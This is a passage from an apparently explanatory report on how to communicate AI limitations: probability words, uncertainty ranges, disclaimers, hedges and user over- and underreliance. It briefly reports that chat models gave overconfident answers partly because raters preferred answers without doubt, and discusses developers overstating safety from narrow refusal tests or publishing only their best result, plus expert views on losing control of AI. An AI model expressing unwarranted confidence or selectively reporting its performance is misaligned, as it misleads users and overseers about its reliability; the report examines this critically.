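The second reaction would be a form of dismissal caused by the warning itself. The evidence that warnings backfire in this way is mixed. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, with about 27,000 people in total. Frightening messages worked better when they told people they could act effectively, but messages without this information did not backfire on average. A warning with no advice is therefore more likely to be weak than harmful. Most of this research concerns health, so applying it to AI is again an inference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about AI, arguing that talking directly about extinction will not build a public movement for safety measures.

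For everyday limitations, the useful action is usually small. "This chatbot invents sources" gives a student a reason to worry, while "This chatbot sometimes invents sources, so open each one before you cite it" also gives the student a way to keep using it. An individual reader can't do much about the risk that an AI system might help someone design a weapon, so an article on that subject could describe a specific safeguard, the evidence that it works and who has the power to require it.

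## Stating uncertainty in words, numbers and ranges

A warning about AI is hard to act on unless people know how likely the harm is. Writers usually express likelihood with words such as "possible" or "unlikely", which different readers interpret very differently. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have tried to solve this problem with verbal probability scales, agreed lists that assign each word a range of probabilities.

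### Scales that tie words to numbers

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia within the year. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* quotes an account in which Kent asked members of the Board of National Estimates for their own figures, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

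Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) for using a few key expressions consistently. His essay opens with an officer explaining aerial photographs. The officer says that there is an airfield at a certain place, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that the country may possibly make it part of its network of strategic bases.

Reports on AI often mix these kinds of statements too. "The model failed 30 of 200 tasks" records what happened. "It almost certainly failed because it misread the images" is a judgment that more tests could settle, and "the next version will probably pass" is a forecast. A reader who doesn't notice the difference may trust the forecast as much as the count.

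The table compares Kent's scale, which Caplan (2015) reprints, with two newer ones. One comes from *ICD 203*, the standard that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American intelligence analysts. The other comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

| Term | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
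| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | Not used |
| Very likely | Not used | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | Not used | 5–20% | 0–10% |

A 60% chance is "likely" on the American scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's, and a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the first but only "unlikely" on the second. Kent had no term for 15%, because his "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and his "probably not" starts at 20%.

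These scales are least useful for very rare events, which may include the worst harms from AI. The lowest term on the American scale covers 1% to 5%, and the IPCC's lowest, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%. A 1-in-100 and a 1-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would both count as exceptionally unlikely, although the first is 10,000 times as large, so writers need to use numbers for such events.

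### What readers take the words to mean

An agreed scale makes writers more consistent, but it helps only readers who know it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement on what "probable" means but much disagreement about most other expressions.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured how much 94 people in the United States disagreed about the meaning of 14 expressions of uncertainty. Each person read 28 sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and then estimated how likely Maria thought it was, from 0% to 100% in steps of five. The sentences were about strangers and everyday facts that nobody could check, so that participants' own knowledge would not affect their answers.

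As a group, people gave higher numbers to more confident expressions, but individual answers varied widely. The most common answer for an expression accounted for only about 28% of responses on average. Two people picked at random had about an 18% chance of giving the same answer, and a typical person's average for an expression was about 9 points away from the group's.

The experiment was mainly meant to compare people with language models. People's answers changed little when a statement was common knowledge, such as the capital of Peru, but the models' own knowledge interfered with their answers. The six models that best matched human answers gave the same expressions numbers that were 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. In one example from June 2024, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two invented studies that both called their conclusion "probable". In the headline about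 human causes of climate change, scientists "conclude", while the one about vaccines and autism mentioned a "possible link". The second headline may be more responsible, but neither accurately conveys what the scientists in the text believed. Newer models may do better, but an editor who uses one to summarize research should still check that the summary keeps words like "probable".

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities terms such as "very likely" were meant to convey. Readers gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean much less than the IPCC's 90% or more, and "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10%. Their answers also varied with their political views and their beliefs about climate change.

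In a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, Budescu and colleagues also found that readers' estimates for the IPCC's probability terms were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. When the sentences gave numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers' estimates moved closer to those definitions, and readers distinguished the terms more clearly.

An experiment with the American intelligence terms had a similar result. Readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time when a range in brackets followed each term, and 32% of the time when they saw no numbers. A table of definitions that readers had to click to open did not help much. An AI developer that defines "unlikely" only in an appendix should expect most readers to supply their own definition. None of these experiments used sentences about AI, but the problem appears in enough languages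 and subjects that it probably affects AI reports too.

### "Possible", "doubtful" and bad news

Two expressions can stand for the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this directionality. "Possible" directs attention to the chance of something happening, and "doubtful" to the chance that it won't. In a 1999 experiment, they described a new migraine treatment. About nine in ten people recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People translate both phrases into a probability of roughly 30%.

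If a model finds a certain kind of software bug in 3 tries out of 10, its maker can truthfully write that it may find the bug, and a critic can just as truthfully write that it is doubtful to do so. This is like the choice between "95% right" and "5% wrong", except that readers can't work out one version from the other without a number. Writing "It finds the bug in about 3 tries out of 10" avoids this problem.

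Elke Weber and Denis Hilton (1990) found that people also tend to give the same probability expression a higher number when the event is worse. The effect is hard to measure because people also consider how common an event is, and severe events are often rare. For example, people think "likely" means a higher probability for snow in December than for snow in October. But Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that severity still raised estimates when they held the underlying chance constant.

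One explanation is that underestimating a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people tend to choose a higher number to be safe. Another is that they may think the speaker is being tactful. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop a medical condition. People thought the chance was higher if the condition was deafness than if it was insomnia, partly because they suspected the doctor of softening bad news.

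The participants in these studies did not read about AI, but readers have at least as much reason to suspect a company of softening bad news about its own product. They may therefore infer quite different probabilities from "it is unlikely that the model will crash your spreadsheet" and "it is unlikely that the model will help someone make a pathogen", even if the company meant the same probability in both.

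### How likely it is and how good the evidence is

A weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain can check its accuracy against thousands of earlier forecasts, but someone who gives a 30% chance that an AI system will cause a major disaster by 2035 has no such record. Because the same probability can rest on different evidence, readers need to know both the number and the evidence behind it.

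The IPCC deals with this by using a second scale for confidence. It has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. ODNI also asks analysts to state both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Its standard tells them not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability". According to research from the National Intelligence University, the standard did not define the confidence levels, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently.

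The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned from a large group of experts, described expert opinion on whether people might lose control of AI within several years. Some experts thought this implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. This makes the disagreement clear, but "modest" could mean 1% or 20%. The second edition, from February 2026, concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. This finding covers only existing systems, but a reader could mistake it for an estimate of how likely future ones are to escape control.

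This problem can arise in a single short sentence. Suppose a developer writes, "The risk that our model will give instructions for making a weapon is low," and the only evidence is a test in which the model refused all 300 dangerous requests that staff sent it.

The test limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If the model answered 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate above 1% is therefore hard to reconcile with the result. The result is easily consistent with a rate of 0.1%, at which the model would have about a 74% chance of refusing all 300.

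However, this calculation assumes that real requests resemble the ones in the test. If the staff wrote every request in English and gave up after one refusal, the test reveals little about an attacker who switches languages and keeps trying. The developer could state both points like this:

"The model refused all 300 dangerous requests in our test, so it probably answers fewer than 1% of requests like these. We have low confidence that this holds for real attackers, because we tested only single requests in English."

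An official who reads this version knows which test to ask for next. If outside experts had instead made thousands of attempts in many languages, the developer could express high confidence, and the official might move on to another danger. An official who read only "the risk is low" would not know which situation applied.

The rewrite also prevents a misunderstanding about scale. If the model received 50,000 dangerous requests a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 500 dangerous answers. The developer would need separate evidence to estimate whether any of them led to an attack, because that would depend on what the person already knew and whether they could get the materials. The word "risk" adds to the confusion because some people use it for the chance of harm and others for the chance combined with the severity.

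A forecaster can write "between 1% and 20%, in my judgment" to show readers how imprecise a guess about an unprecedented event is. A figure like "a 7.3% chance of losing control of AI" implies more precision than such a guess deserves, and some writers object to numbers in general for this reason. But "unlikely" is also a guess, and it is harder to check. A practical drawback of the range is that a headline writer can print the 20% and drop the rest.

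### What admitting uncertainty costs

Scientists and officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read short texts about a figure, such as the number of tigers in India or unemployed people in Britain.

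Some people saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another group read a vague statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

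| Compared with the figure alone | Range | Vague admission |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced trust in the figure and hardly affected trust in its source. The vague admission of the same uncertainty reduced trust more. People's opinions of immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to uncertainty about them. That is encouraging for a divisive subject such as AI.

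People who read "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" found the figure no more uncertain than people who read it without the hedging word. Likewise, a reporter who writes that a model is "around 90% accurate" probably conveys no uncertainty.

Small differences in format may matter too. In one experiment, people trusted an unemployment figure about half a point less on a seven-point scale when it came with "±99,000", but hardly less when it came with "range between 17,000 and 215,000", which is the same interval. The plus-or-minus sign did not clearly reduce trust in the next experiment, so the effect may not be reliable.

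Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the *BBC News* website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some versions of the article gave the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of those versions considered the rate slightly more uncertain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated a comparison of numerical ranges and vague statements of uncertainty with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a vague statement that the figure was uncertain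 lowered it by 0.26. The vague statement also lowered trust in the people who produced the figure by 0.12 points, while the range had no clear effect on that trust.

In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read about daily COVID-19 deaths, either in the past week or in a forecast for the next. Saying vaguely that the figure was uncertain again lowered trust in it, but giving a range did not. Neither affected trust in the source, and forecasts fared no worse than current figures. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study.

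Ranges may do little to reduce trust partly because readers don't take them in. In the second study, people considered a forecast of 591 deaths no more uncertain when they also read that the number could be anywhere from 371 to 1,081. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain a figure seemed. They suggested that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide without more context.

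If the aim is calibrated trust rather than more trust, readers should rely less on a figure with a very wide range. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, for example, but the range ran from under two hours to more than 20. A reporter could explain what that range implies with a sentence such as "METR can't tell from this test whether the model can handle a typical working day's task or only a morning's". No one has tested whether adding such a sentence improves readers' judgment.

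A vague admission of uncertainty can also mislead readers by making them too doubtful. The official unemployment figure was accurate to within about 5%, but people who read that it could be "somewhat higher or lower" became much more doubtful than those who saw the range. Readers could likewise put too little trust in a careful test of an AI model if they read only that "results may vary".

All these experiments concerned what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the number itself. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind the number, and writers usually convey it as a list of caveats. For AI, indirect uncertainty is often larger. A developer may know a benchmark score to within one percentage point but have little idea whether the questions resemble real work or whether the model saw them during training. The experiments found that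 ranges do little harm to trust, but they don't show how readers would react if a developer admitted these gaps in the evidence.

### When experts disagree

Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on different kinds of scientific uncertainty. Quantified uncertainty, such as an error range, usually had either a positive effect or no effect on people's beliefs and the source's credibility. Disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects.

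Readers likely respond differently to a measurement range than to a disagreement between experts. A range comes from one source who appears to know how large the error might be. When two experts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and most readers can't tell which. They may side with the expert they already agree with, or decide that nobody knows anything.

Experts disagree about some of the most important questions in AI, and reducing their disagreement to an average or a range could mislead readers. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1% and five put it at 40%. The average is 20.5%, which none of them believes. "Between 1% and 40%" is correct, but it might suggest that every expert is unsure where in that range the answer lies, when they are actually split into two groups, each confident in its own estimate.

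It would be more accurate to write that five of the ten consider the disaster very improbable, that the other five put it at 40%, and that they disagree mainly about, say, whether AI can speed up its own development. The reader can then look for evidence on that point. A writer can also mention what both groups accept, such as the results of current tests, so that disagreement about the future doesn't cast doubt on what is already known. Reporting the split may still make readers trust the experts somewhat less, but hiding it would give them a false picture of the evidence.

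### Companies that people already distrust

The experiments on trust used sources that most people have no strong reason to distrust. The *BBC News* readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7 on average. AI companies can't assume that people will trust them as much.

In August 2026, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described surveys in Europe and America in which people distrusted both AI and the executives who promote it. In October, Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

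American results point the same way, although they concern technology companies in general. In a November 2026 Pew survey, 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). Only 4% had a great deal of confidence and 29% a fair amount, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds*, 2026).

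These polls measure whether people like the companies or trust their motives, not whether they believe a particular number. Someone may dislike a company and still accept its published error rate. But a range will not reassure someone who does suspect the company. Suppose a developer runs five tests and publishes only the best result, with a correct margin of error. The margin shows how precise that one score is, but the suspicious reader wants to know about the other four. An outside evaluator who saw all five could provide that information.

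Distrusted speakers can still be convincing when they argue against their own interests. In an experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), people read arguments about the power of courts and prosecutors. A convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker law enforcement but very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. An AI company that writes "our model misreads about one invoice in ten" is in a similar position, because the admission could lose it customers.

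Some admissions can benefit the company that makes them. "We cannot rule out that our model could help attack a power grid" admits a possible danger, but it also implies that the model is powerful, and it may protect the company if something goes wrong. Readers who notice this have reason to discount the statement. A specific failure rate that makes the product look worse is harder to dismiss as advertising.

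Vague admissions of uncertainty might damage trust in AI companies more than in official statisticians, because readers would suspect evasion, or less, because people who already distrust a company have little trust left to lose. Researchers could test this by attributing the same error rate to a company, a government institute or a university, and adding a range, a vague admission or nothing. If the true rate is 10% and readers of the company's version expect 30%, the company has a credibility problem that better wording may not fix.

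## Warnings, disclaimers and users' reliance on AI answers

Few people read system cards, and most learn about a chatbot's limits from a disclaimer, a notice near the chat window that appears whatever the answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Researchers have tested these disclaimers, longer warnings, and expressions of doubt within answers. Some of these tests measure only whether people trust the system less afterwards, which doesn't show whether their trust better matches the system's reliability.

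### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose users estimate how likely each of a system's answers is to be right. Calibration error is the typical distance between those estimates and the truth. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

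calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, confₘ is the average confidence in that group, and accₘ is the share of its answers that were right. A score of zero is perfect, and underconfidence raises the score as much as an equal amount of overconfidence.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

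A general disclaimer can correct users' average confidence without helping them tell which answers are wrong. If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right and users have 90% confidence in every answer, their calibration error is 0.10. A disclaimer that lowers their confidence to 80% for every answer brings that error to zero. If the model's own confidence also averages 80%, the disclaimer closes the average calibration gap, which is the difference between the users' confidence and the model's. But users still have as much confidence in the 20 wrong answers as in the 80 right ones.

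Now suppose a more specific warning marks 25 of the answers as doubtful, and 15 of those are wrong. Users give the marked answers 40% confidence and the rest 93%.

| Users' confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in every answer | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 80% in every answer, after a general disclaimer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40% in 25 marked answers, 93% in the other 75 | Almost 0 | 0.81 |

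If users check every answer they are less than 85% sure of, they check none of the 100 answers before the disclaimer and miss all 20 errors. After the disclaimer, they check all 100, which may take as long as doing the work themselves. With the specific warning, they check 25 and can catch 15 of the errors.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and discrimination in experiments with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

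Participants could not see the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured this as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, participants read the explanations that the models normally gave. They discriminated only slightly better than chance.

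| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users also had a much larger calibration error than the models did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users overestimated the models' accuracy.

The second experiment varied the explanations, which began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and gave long reasons, short reasons or none. People sensibly had less confidence in answers that expressed doubt. But they also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, which did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

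Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed their existing data to see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the cases in which a doubtful, middling or confident phrase happened to fit it. In those cases, users' calibration and discrimination both came closer to the model's.

However, the matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but most didn't know enough to find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Expressions of doubt are more useful to people who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

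All three models are long out of date, so the size of these gaps is only of historical interest. The effect of length may well persist, because it depends on how people read.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt in AI answers. In September 2023, 404 Americans each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

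| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges clearly improved accuracy, while the smaller effect of impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did best, which is unsurprising given that half of the AI's answers were wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw its answers without hedges.

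The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. One reason is that the hedges led people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also seem to have become warier of the AI in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

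Random hedges would be less helpful from a more accurate system. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for a system that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would leave users with about two fewer correct answers in 100. The gains and losses would balance for a system that was right about 74% of the time. This rough calculation from exploratory figures suggests that as models improve, hedges need to reflect real doubt about the answer.

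First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Microsoft's design guidance presents such hedges as a way to reduce overreliance, but Microsoft warns that these measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

Models from 2023 rarely expressed doubt unless asked to. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 exam questions to nine of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the researchers asked the questions without further instructions, at most 5% of answers contained any phrase about certainty. Across prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a level of certainty or both, 20% of answers contained confident phrases and 14% doubtful ones. Only 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the doubtful ones, so the phrases carried some information about accuracy. The researchers traced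 the overconfidence partly to training on human feedback, because raters preferred answers without expressions of doubt.

These error rates are also out of date, but the same paper includes a test of how people react to the phrases. In it, 25 people chose whether to rely on an AI's answer about an obscure capital city or look it up later. They relied on about 90% of the answers that began with a confident phrase and looked up about 90% of those that began with a doubtful one. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements such as "The answer is...". Readers may attach different probabilities to "I'm not sure", but these participants treated answers without any such phrase as confident.

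### Testing "AI can make mistakes"

Unlike hedges, disclaimers stay the same from answer to answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research in June 2026 and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. They also found that nearly every study measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. The evidence on disclaimers comes from a few experiments of widely varying quality.

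Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran the most direct test of the standard notice in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other, supposedly from ChatGPT, with or without the notice. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

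The title overstates this result. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 32% with the notice. The students gave ChatGPT's advice little weight even without the notice, so the notice could not have reduced their trust much. Because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, the experiment can't show whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad.

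*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested how 400 people relied on advice from GPT-4o. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question, read the advice, and then answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right half the time.

One group saw the advice unmodified. Another saw it with a disclaimer that they should verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw it with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT cases in which the advice differed from a participant's first answer.

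| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The highlighting and the implied answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they may have made people less likely to follow right advice too. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. That is the best evidence for disclaimers, but it rests on two questions, and Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, so one result this strong could easily be luck. The disclaimer did not clearly improve the ratio in the jar task.

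A longer warning lowers trust more reliably. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Jiawei Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the standard notice with a set of cards that each explained one risk of using a chatbot and gave an example conversation. All 500 participants then read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 among people who had seen only the notice and 2.73 among those who had seen the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

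The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In their comments, many participants said they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. The cards did shift preferences from chatbots toward web search for medical questions, though not for companionship.

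When shown only the notice, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their views closer to those of better-informed participants. The researchers describe this as a correction, and they may be right, but the study did not measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. If GPT-5.2's health answers were mostly good, the cards may have reduced some trust that was deserved.

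Knowing more about AI may not be enough to catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Physicians who were shown suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those shown suggestions without them. Some of that difference may come from good suggestions helping the second group, since both groups could use ChatGPT. Even so, the training did not enable physicians to discard the bad suggestions and reason as well as their colleagues.

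Another study that Blanchard and colleagues review similarly found that a warning about AI as a source of information made people trust AI less in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence because users take them as a sign of honesty. The study's 52 participants, mostly well educated, rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much participants said it influenced them. They rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so the question probably didn't measure influence well. The claim about overconfidence is based on written comments, including one from a participant who had more confidence in an AI that seemed aware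 of its limits.

The idea is plausible enough to deserve a proper test, but the LSAT results do not support it. In those results, among people who followed the advice, only the group that saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

The standard notice probably does very little. One likely reason is that most people already know AI makes mistakes, as surveys show. Most of these experiments also lasted a single session, while real users see the same line hundreds of times and may stop noticing it.

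### When users reject good advice

Users lose out when they trust good advice less. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes of underreliance, including overestimating one's own ability and distrusting machines because of past errors.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) ran the classic experiments on how people react to an algorithm's past errors. Participants could tie a bonus to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person. One task was to predict how well business school students had done. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. The researchers called this reaction "algorithm aversion".

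Later experiments showed that the aversion is neither universal nor permanent. In 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although experienced forecasters did not. Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers before seeing them at work. After seeing both make errors, people relied less on the algorithm, but not if they had also seen that it could learn.

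These studies used forecasts and numerical estimates, so it is uncertain how far they apply to chatbots. The medical students who mostly ignored ChatGPT seem to show aversion, but they might have ignored a human adviser just as readily after committing to a diagnosis.

People can also fail to benefit from a good model without being averse to it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants did no better than those who used their ordinary resources, and a warning to trust the model less would not have fixed that.

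Losing trust after an error can be reasonable. Suppose a new user thinks that a system's error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and the first answer turns out to be wrong. An error is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so the user should now be about 91% sure that the rate is 20%. A user who already knew from a large test that the rate was 2% would have little reason to change their mind. Publishing a system's error rate may prevent some underreliance, because people would then know how many errors to expect when the system is working normally.

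### Warnings that say where to look

The most promising warnings describe where a system fails. Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people who used AI to spot fake reviews and classify satellite images and birds. Some participants read short descriptions of the kinds of cases the AI handled badly. The descriptions helped them catch errors and led them to rely on the AI more when it was more accurate. A warning that lowered trust in every answer could not have had both effects. However, none of these tasks involved a chatbot, and it is harder to describe the weak spots of a system that people can ask about anything.

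Giving users a way to check an answer can also help. In a 2025 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while listing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that experiment opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The mere presence of respectable links may therefore explain some of the effect, which is worrying because a model can cite a respectable source for a claim it doesn't support.

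Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence beside the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to choose between using an AI's judgment of a factual claim and doing more research. Participants overwhelmingly called the evidence the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less often when the AI also explained its verdict. The information people call useful doesn't always improve their decisions, but evidence at least gives them something to compare with the answer.

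Companies can often find out where their customer chatbots fail. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information about bereavement fares, even though the correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website. Unlike "AI can make mistakes", the warning "This assistant sometimes gets bereavement fares wrong, so check the fare page before you book" would have shown the customer which part of the answer to doubt.

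A selective warning can also make people trust the unmarked answers too much. In the example of 100 answers, users were 93% confident in the 5 wrong answers that the warning missed, more than they were before any warning. The experimental evidence is mixed on how serious this problem is. People relied on plain statements about capital cities as readily as on confident ones, but those who saw hedges on half of their medical answers seem to have become warier of the rest. A company that marks its doubtful answers should therefore measure how often the unmarked ones are wrong, and it could print that figure in the notice.

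## Framing and public support for oversight

Oversight means the rules, required testing and outside review that apply to AI developers and their systems. A supporter of oversight might worry that stories about AI's mistakes will make AI seem too weak to need it. Several experiments have measured how articles and headlines about AI affect which policies people support, though most tested messages about benefits or dangers rather than limitations.

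### An article about benefits and an article about risks

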